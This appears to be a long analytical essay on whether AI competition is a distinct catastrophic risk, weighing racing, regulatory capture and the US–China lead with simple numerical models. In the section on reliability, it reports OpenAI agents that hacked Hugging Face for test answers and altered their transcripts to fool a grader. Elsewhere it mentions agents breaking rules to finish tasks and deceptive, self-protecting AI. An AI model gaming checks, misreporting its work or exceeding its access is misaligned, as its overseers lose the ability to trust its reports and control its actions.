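Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought in 2019 that it remained to be seen whether this scenario was plausible. Even if it is, the AI race may not be its cause. Two hostile states that developed the tracking technology slowly would end up in the same position. A race would mainly leave them less time to hide their weapons better or agree on limits. Preventive war is a clearer case of a risk caused by racing, because there would be no motive for it without the race.

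The handover of decisions to AI is harder to judge. In the story that Hendrycks and colleagues tell, people begin by letting AI draft their emails and end up controlled by systems that deceive them and protect themselves. That ending depends on misalignment, so it fails the test. In a version where the systems stay obedient, companies let them choose suppliers, then hire staff, then set strategy, because rivals that do so react faster. Regulators use AI to keep up. After a generation, few people understand how the food supply works, and managers approve recommendations they can't assess.

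Sienicki and Sienicki count such an outcome as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently loses its influence over the future and has no realistic way to restore it, even if everyone is alive and rich. They stress that delegation alone doesn't count, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace the systems. Competition could make the loss last, because any company or country that took decisions back would become slower than its rivals, and none would want to go first. But if everyone agreed to slow down together, obedient systems would help people relearn what they had forgotten, so the loss would be permanent only if they never reached such an agreement.

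It is also unclear how much of the handover is due to competition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that people may hand over decisions because it is convenient, and a monopoly or a government department could do so without any rival. Competition increases the disadvantage of refusing. By this test, racing has a small category of its own, mainly wars over AI and perhaps a permanent handover of control. Most of the other harms that Hendrycks and colleagues place under the AI race are better described as misuse, misalignment or accidents that racing makes more likely.

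### What depends on the choice

Listing racing as a separate risk makes it clear that addressing it is a job for governments. Bengio and colleagues summarise the safety frameworks of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These cover risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates its own research, but none covers competition. That is understandable, since a framework sets out what a company will do when one of its models becomes dangerous, and no company can end a race by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rival governments can sometimes cooperate on such problems.

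Treating racing as its own category can also make blame harder to assign. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that calling a problem "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company that skipped a test under competitive pressure might welcome that description, even though someone there still decided to skip it.

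Classification also influences what people measure. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, sorts incidents under the MIT headings. The most common are "Lack of capability or robustness", with 253 incidents, and "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with 193. Competitive dynamics isn't among the top five. This is only weak evidence that competition does little harm, because people file a crash or a scam under its immediate cause. A separate heading at least keeps competition in view, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, recommends the MIT repository for spotting "emerging areas like competitive dynamics". But measuring the dangers that pass the test would require different data, such as how many weapons can fire without human approval, how many minutes of warning commanders have, and whether companies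 can still run essential services when their AI is switched off.

Finally, analysts could use the test to avoid the double counting that a separate category can lead to. They would estimate misuse, misalignment and accidents at the actual level of competition, and count under racing only the catastrophes that would remain if those three were rare. A war over a rival's lead in AI would go under racing, while a theft made possible by rushed security would go under misuse, even if the race was the main reason for the rush.

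## The case that competition is overstated or helps safety

Sceptics about the danger of racing argue that competition helps make ordinary products safe. A company that sells an unsafe product can lose customers, face lawsuits and struggle to hire, and competition adds to this pressure because customers and staff can go to rivals. On this view, racing may do little to raise the risk of catastrophe and may even lower it.

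### Customers, staff and lawsuits

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare aviation and self-driving car companies with social media companies. The first two have good commercial reasons to be safe, because people can tell who caused a crash and the law makes that company pay, whereas social media companies lack these reasons. Narayanan has also said, in remarks reported by O'Reilly, that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", without a pause in AI.

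This mechanism is weakest for catastrophes. If someone used a model to help make a virus, investigators might never learn which model it was. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so for one worth $200 billion, the threat of lawsuits would reflect at most a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe that caused $2 trillion of damage.

Customers can't easily judge rare dangers either. Suppose one developer's models have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a competitor's have a 0.2 percent chance. After five years, there is an 89 percent chance that neither has caused one, in which case their records would look the same even though the competitor's models are ten times safer.

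Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a company can create rewards for safety that the market would not otherwise provide. He calls this a "race to the top" and describes it most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, people who care about it take jobs there, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He reports that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety research once Anthropic publishes it. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

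Safety frameworks are the usual example of competition helping safety, and they did spread, with 12 on Bengio and colleagues' list. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely.

The distinction matters because the least careful developer can account for most of the danger. Suppose four developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17 percent. If the four careful developers follow a good example and halve their risk, the total falls only to 13.5 percent. If the fifth developer instead lowered its risk to 2 percent, the total would fall to 9.6 percent.

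Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that the strategy also speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on the others and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He also says that a company can set an example to some extent even when it is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes these points as a reason not to lead. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence while teaching them safety practices that are "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much it matters to applicants.

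Hypothetically, if Anthropic's example led every developer to do 10 percent more safety work each month, but its presence brought dangerous systems 20 percent sooner, the total safety work done before those systems arrived would fall by 12 percent. Amodei cites his company's record as evidence that the strategy works. That record can show that Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead, but not how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

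Investors may tolerate caution more than the race-to-the-bottom argument suggests. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 7 percent that morning, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. An index provider was adding the stock the same day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, but there is no sign that they penalized the delay. The blog also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. A company could therefore gain an unearned reputation for restraint, and one that really holds back may get no credit.

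### Reliability as a selling point

Safety and capability overlap, because a system that follows instructions reliably is also easier to sell. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" for this idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

Customers notice bad behaviour. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites trustworthiness problems that both OpenAI and Anthropic had with their models, and predicts that once one company finds a fix, the other will have to hurry to match it. The Tech Trenches author went back to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model when its successor stopped following instructions within weeks. A director at the chip company AMD found that, across 6,852 sessions, the median length of the model's visible reasoning had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 600. These complaints concern everyday quality, which customers can judge. Several other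 failures are harder for customers to see, or don't bother them.

| Failure | Does the customer notice? | Does the customer want it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invents facts or ignores instructions | Usually, and soon | Yes |
| An agent breaks a rule to finish its task | Sometimes | Not always, because the task gets done |
| The model helps a user plan an attack | Yes, if the customer is the attacker | No |
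| The model would deceive people in a rare situation | Not until it happens | Yes, but too late |
| Staff gradually lose the skills to check the AI's work | Slowly | Perhaps, but checking costs money now |

OpenAI's agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 belong in the second row. They were trying to do well on a test, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts that they broke in because they expected to find answers there, then altered their transcripts to fool the automated grader. A customer who saw only the final score might have been satisfied with their work.

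Rare failures are also hard for developers to foresee. Kolt (2024) calls large and unpredictable harms from unsafe AI "algorithmic black swans" and attributes them partly to new abilities that can appear without warning as models grow. The argument from reliability therefore applies well to frequent, visible accidents but poorly to misuse and loss of control.

### Whether "race" is the right word

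Other sceptics think "race" is the wrong word for the competition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses a definition under which an arms race requires two comparable states to increase military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Defence budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. By one estimate, the US spent $5 billion on defence AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of its defence budget. Scharre adds that AI isn't itself a weapon and is more like electricity than a missile.

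These figures are six years old, and military budgets leave out private companies, which do most of the investing. The definition also concerns spending, but people who warn of a race fear catastrophe from poor testing, and Scharre agrees with them about that. He thinks states that merely believe they are racing may field systems before testing them properly. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, judged this belief more dangerous than falling behind. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less secure, but most of the danger remains whichever term is used.

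The military comparison fits companies even less well. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading firms seek profit and don't build weapons, and that people disagree about which statistics show who is ahead. These are good reasons not to call commercial competition an "arms race", but a firm can still skimp on testing to protect its market share.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has argued since 2022 that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are hurrying doesn't make it wise to join in.

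Whether she is right depends on which cities the soldiers attack. Suppose the treasure is worth 1 to the city that gets it and −1 to its rival, a city loses 10 if it is attacked, and any horse has a 20 percent chance of containing soldiers. A city that is sure to get its horse in first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. If the soldiers attack only the city that let them in, staying out has an expected payoff of 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, so the city should let its rival win. If they attack both cities, staying out has an expected payoff of −0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −2.8, so the city should race.

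Grace's image therefore fits an AI system that damages only the country or company that deployed it. With a system that could spread across the world, the payoffs resemble those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms race towards a loss. In both cases, Grace is right that leaders won't try to persuade their rivals to slow down if they assume it can't be done. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that rivals may hold back out of self-interest suggests it could be worth trying.

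The prize for winning may also be smaller than developers think. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the first company with a fully self-improving model might gain only a month or two, because rivals can hire its workers and the lead already changes hands regularly. A smaller prize gives companies less reason to cut corners, but close rivals have more reason to cut them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so halving both the lead and enmity leaves the danger unchanged.

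Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the AI race has a finishing line. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they summarise one from May 2025 with the claim that no capability threshold will have sudden effects. They think turning a new ability into products and reorganising work around it takes a long time. They expect any arms races to happen in particular sectors, and would leave them to those sectors' regulators.

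However, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. An attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before doing harm. To limit misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that safety doesn't depend on controlling who has the technology. They argue that controls on AI would constantly erode because adversaries can match the best models within months. If resilience worked well enough, one developer's carelessness would matter much less.

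Derek Thompson, the journalist Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore have to stop companies from releasing some products. Speed also matters somewhat in Kapoor and Narayanan's own argument. They accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare, and complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If governments are slow to build defences, faster AI development leaves a longer period in which attackers have the advantage.

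### Errors that a monopolist would also make

Many failures can happen without competition. The coding error that made GPT-2 write offensive text could have happened at a university. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 American service members. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. Its managers were in a hurry, but the programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a competitor.

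Scharre also reports that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. Both navies competed in the same Cold War race, so much of the difference probably comes from how each navy ran its boats. The race itself could also have contributed, since the side that is behind takes more risks in some models.

A monopolist can cut tests to meet a deadline, but competition adds a deadline that no manager can postpone. Scharre thinks that without competition, armed forces might manage AI safety more or less satisfactorily, with some accidents. Many of the errors would remain, but there would be more time to find them.

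Evidence from the AI industry doesn't settle how much difference competition makes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns against treating the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A sceptic could conclude that these incidents happen because the science is immature, and that any developer would have had the same trouble. But these companies all compete with one another, so competitive pressure could equally explain the incidents. We can't separate the two explanations because every frontier developer has rivals.

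A developer without competitors would also have fewer people with a reason to expose its faults. In his essay, Amodei drew further attention to the failure of OpenAI's agents and said every frontier company should act as if the same thing had happened to it. His recruiting mechanism also depends on competition, because a researcher who disliked a monopolist's practices could not leave for a more careful company.

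Outsiders can do some of this work. When Google claimed in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. Their scrutiny was useful, but they couldn't check the claim without Google's help. A law could give outsiders access to a monopolist's records, whereas competing companies have commercial reasons to keep theirs secret.

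### Who gains from rules against racing

Some critics suspect that the leading companies warn about racing because they would profit from rules that slow it. In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and having the companies agree to limit the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accused the companies of trying to "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

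Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects the criticism of Amodei to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in the United States in its 40 years.

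Regulatory capture would work mainly through fixed costs. A required audit costing $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $50 billion, but half the revenue at a company with sales of $100 million. The American Conservative predicts that the burden will fall on newcomers, and questions the independence of METR, the evaluation group that Amodei suggested. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* adds that a slowdown would give the leading companies time to recover what they have spent, and that limits on chip exports could hold back Chinese competitors.

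How much a law burdens smaller developers depends on how lawmakers write it. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei's November proposals would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would pay nothing. The blog objects that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs as Anthropic with far less money. Exempting newcomers would remove this drawback, which any such law would have, but it would leave some of the most capable models unchecked.

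Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay omitted product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than a start-up because liability grows with what a product does. In November, Amodei wrote that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than federal law. Mowshowitz, usually a critic, agrees with him on both points. But Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden some state AI rules. A member of Anthropic's policy staff then said the company would change that part.

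Other critics accept the danger but distrust the companies offering the remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes AI's risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but wouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, then suggest how to organise safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

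A company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so suspicion about its motives is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Regulatory capture could even reduce the danger from racing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, so a law that shut out smaller firms might do the same, while giving the remaining firms higher profits and more power. People who fear concentrated power could reasonably oppose such a law even if they accepted the model.

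### Three different claims

Someone who says that competition is overstated may mean that it raises the risk only slightly, that it lowers the risk through some pathways, or that it raises the risk but isn't the main cause. These claims need different evidence, and much of it is missing. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) observed that researchers had not adequately studied the conditions that make racing more or less severe.

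If competition multiplies the risk only slightly, ending the race would achieve little. For example, raising each of the invented risks in the first section by a tenth takes the total from 5.9 to 6.5 percent. Researchers could support this claim by showing that companies or periods with strong and weak rivalry have similar testing times, safety budgets and rates of serious incidents. They would need a lot of data, because finding 12 incidents under each condition, over the same amount of AI use, wouldn't rule out that racing had doubled the rate.

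Racing could lower the risk from some pathways, giving them a multiplier below 1, and still be dangerous overall. If it halved the risk of accidents but doubled the other two risks, the total would be 10.2 percent, compared with 11.6 percent if it doubled all three. Evidence that racing lowers one of these risks would be a drop in that kind of failure when new rivals enter, among models of similar capability. Field studies in other industries have sometimes found that competition improves safety. For AI, researchers would have to measure each pathway separately, because fewer everyday errors could hide a growing risk of rare catastrophes. To show that a race to the top produced the improvement, they would also need evidence that rivals copied the leader's practices and that its lead hadn't done safety more harm than good.

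Racing could also contribute to the risk without being its main cause. If it raised each risk by half, the total would be 8.8 percent, and 5.9 percent would remain after the race ended. This claim would gain support if incidents continued at about two thirds of their previous rate after a common rule eased competition. Investigators could also look for the same errors in organisations without rivals, as with the V-22's missing tests. Someone who held this view might still want to end the race, since that one measure would remove a third of the risk.

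## The case that falling behind is the greater danger

A person can believe that racing makes AI more dangerous and still oppose slowing down. If a careful country or company slows down alone, others will continue, and an authoritarian state or a reckless firm may build the most powerful AI instead. On this view, that outcome would add more risk than racing does.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of that lead for safety work (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In November 2026 Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. He also wrote that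 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He supports slowing down, but only as far as the United States can without losing its lead.

The US government puts more weight on winning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has the title *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues cite it as a case of using the fear of losing ground as an argument against regulation. In September 2026 President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would go on leading China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought he was right. A slogan about the prize doesn't show that slowing down would raise the total risk, though. That conclusion depends on four premises:

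1. If the leader slows down, the rival will build powerful AI first.
2. The rival would be less careful.
3. The leader can turn its lead into safety work.
4. Losing to the rival would be about as bad as a catastrophe.

The argument is weaker for companies than for countries, because a government can make all its companies follow the same rule, but nobody can easily make rival states do so. Amodei also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent anything that can be invented. People who believe this see little point in an indefinite pause.

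### Whether China would get there first

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a seven-month American pause probably wouldn't let Chinese developers catch up, even though most estimates put their models six or seven months behind. Chinese developers stay this close by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have already proven, and buying training data after the price has fallen. Without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

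Limits on computing power would shorten the lead more, but by less than one might expect. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones and that this alone gives them a 13-month lead. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, halving the Americans' computing power would shorten their lead by a little over three months.

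These estimates rest on little evidence about how much Chinese companies gain by copying. Leads can also shrink suddenly. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1 model had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. But Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that China's best AI chips were falling further behind, which would make it harder for China to take the lead by itself.

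Chinese companies' copying of American ones also weakens the case for going faster, since a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rival. If American companies stopped the copying, China would fall further behind, but an American pause would no longer slow China down.

### What China's leaders want

The argument is more urgent if Beijing is trying to reach AGI first, and experts disagree about whether it is. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He pointed to national programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative, which promote the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. Rendall and colleagues point out that there is nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States invented and spread almost all of the story that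 China is racing to superintelligence. They also cite an NBC report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated to establish China as the leading AI power". Its evidence is that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, so its interpretation needs some caution. Most of this evidence is also compatible with Chan's view, because a government can want to lead in AI, and to use it in war, without trying to reach AGI first. Even Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly implies a finishing line.

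It is hard to tell from outside whether Beijing is racing to build AGI. A government racing in secret would not announce it, so the lack of public statements is weak evidence that it isn't. The lack of a huge national project would be better evidence, but China is short of advanced chips and might not be able to build one even if it wanted to. Chinese companies could also reach AGI without a government plan by following American companies, and the Communist Party could then take over what they had built. But Rendall and colleagues warn that if Beijing isn't racing now, an American effort to win could persuade it to start.

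### Whether the rival would be less careful

According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results in 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common method of bypassing safeguards on a version of DeepSeek's R1, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

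This is good evidence about misuse, especially since Chinese developers often release weights that anyone can download. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because a company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests without knowing how to control a system smarter than its staff. American companies don't know how to control such a system either. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims.

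A rival's carelessness may also depend on how close the race is. Anthropic expects that if the United States and China were nearly level, companies in both countries would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It therefore wants the United States to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, mainly by tightening controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Slowing Chinese companies would lengthen the lead without American developers having to hurry.

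### Spending a six-month lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter. Working on alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal.

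In an example with invented numbers, a country is six months ahead in developing AI, and whoever finishes first decides the outcome. The country's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the country does no extra safety work, 15 percent after three months of work and 10 percent after six. But the work uses up the lead, so the country's chance of finishing first falls from 95 percent with no extra work to 80 percent after three months and 50 percent after six.

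| | Keep all six months | Spend three | Spend all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if the rival's AI has a 20% risk | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Catastrophe, if the rival's AI has a 40% risk | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Catastrophe or a rival's victory | 24% | 32% | 55% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than a hurried leader, spending the whole lead is safest. If the rival is twice as dangerous, spending half is best. Keeping the whole lead is clearly best only in the last row, which counts any victory by the rival as a catastrophe, however careful the rival is.

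The last row corresponds to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. At lower levels of enmity, keeping all six months of the lead is better than spending three only if a rival's safe victory is at least a third as bad as a catastrophe, or a ninth as bad if the rival's AI is twice as dangerous. Believing that a rival's victory would be this bad justifies keeping the lead, but it also makes the race more dangerous, because higher enmity in the model leads both sides to cut safety.

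### How bad it would be to lose

Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could let totalitarian rule last indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable but think an American monopoly could also produce a dictator at home. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

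During the Cold War some Americans said "Better dead than Red". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, worry that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

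*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build. But if China's system also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, holding back would carry a 2 percent risk of loss of control and an 18 percent risk of Chinese dominance. Building would then be the better choice only if dominance were more than about 44 percent as bad as loss of control.

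### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Someone who wants to race must believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and find three dangers in racing.

One risk of racing to stay ahead is preventive war. China might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres before the United States finished building superintelligence. China would have no reason to attack if it didn't know what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to hide the project, but its size would make that difficult. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that the Americans had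 no lead left to use for safety work. Chinese spies could also erase the lead by stealing the research, and if they couldn't, an attack would become more tempting.

The United States could also lose control of its own system. A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, because rivals would catch up if progress were slow, and that speed leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be worse than losing control of a weaker one. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, which would endanger the democracy the race was meant to protect.

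Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. Their illustrative payoffs, read to fit that definition of a trust dilemma, are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will too. So inspections would not need to be perfect, and satellites could spot the enormous data centres that racing would require.

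The argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who relied on a decisive advantage. It is weaker against those who only want to keep a moderate lead, such as Anthropic, which sees the contest as having no end point. An attack on a nuclear power may also be unlikely. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and find it hard to imagine a war over activity that looks harmless.

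The trust dilemma also depends on both governments thinking that superintelligence is very dangerous. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". A president who agreed with him might want to build superintelligence even if China held back, and the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how much danger would remain after developers had done their best to reduce it.

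### A deal before a race

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a great deal of risk would remain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter than that, so using all of it would not give the United States enough time. If six months of safety work in the example lowered the leader's risk only from 20 to 18 percent, using the whole lead would leave the total risk at 19 percent with the equally dangerous rival, and raise it from 21 to 29 percent with the more dangerous one.

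Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. Amodei also wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but he made this the last of three steps, though he said the steps need not be strictly in order.

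In the example, suppose both countries agreed to wait until their AI had only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival cheated, it would finish first with its 40 percent risk. The leader's best choice alone carries a 20 percent risk, so the agreement would be safer if the rival had more than a 57 percent chance of keeping its word. But for someone who considers a rival's victory a catastrophe, a delay would not be enough. If each side still had an even chance of winning, the chance of a catastrophe or a rival's victory would be above 50 percent even if nobody cheated, compared with 24 percent for keeping the lead. To satisfy that person, an agreement would have to stop either side from dominating the other.

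China presumably also worries about falling behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual agreement. This is a problem for Anthropic's view that talks go best when the United States has a large lead. A large lead may persuade China to negotiate, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that makes the lead permanent.

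## How intense the race is and how to measure it

Most of the arguments so far depend on how intense the race is. The speed of AI progress is a poor guide to that, because a monopolist with the same AI tools could go just as fast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that METR found Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely because AI helps with the work.

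Armstrong and colleagues' race model suggests measuring three things instead: how far ahead the leader is (Δ), how bad losing would be (e, for "enmity"), and how much speed a team gains by skipping safety work (k). When capabilities are public, the model gives the leader's safety level as Δ/e, assuming that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units, the same reasoning gives Δ/(ke). The leader is therefore under more pressure to cut safety when its lead is smaller or when e or k is larger.

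With a lead of 0.3, an enmity (e) of 0.6 and a slowdown from safety work (k) of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the lead halves, safety falls to 0.25, and it returns to 0.5 if engineers find a way to halve the slowdown from the same safety work. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', the safety level is instead μ/(ken), where n is the number of teams and μ the range of capabilities, so it no longer depends on the lead. Neither formula includes the rate of progress.

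### How close the competitors are

The best public evidence of how close the race is comes from Epoch AI's record of which model leads the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 lead changes between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

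That count treats every model as a separate competitor, so a monopolist that released a better model every seven weeks would produce the same statistic. For example, it includes OpenAI's o1 taking the record from o1-mini. Globaia, a website that charts the Epoch data by company, shows that the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023. This measures rivalry better, although it covers a longer period.

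The gaps are small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point (ProPakistani, 2026), which is less than four weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The index can't reliably detect a gap that small. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about six months of progress. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be measurement error, and two companies that look level could be a few months apart.

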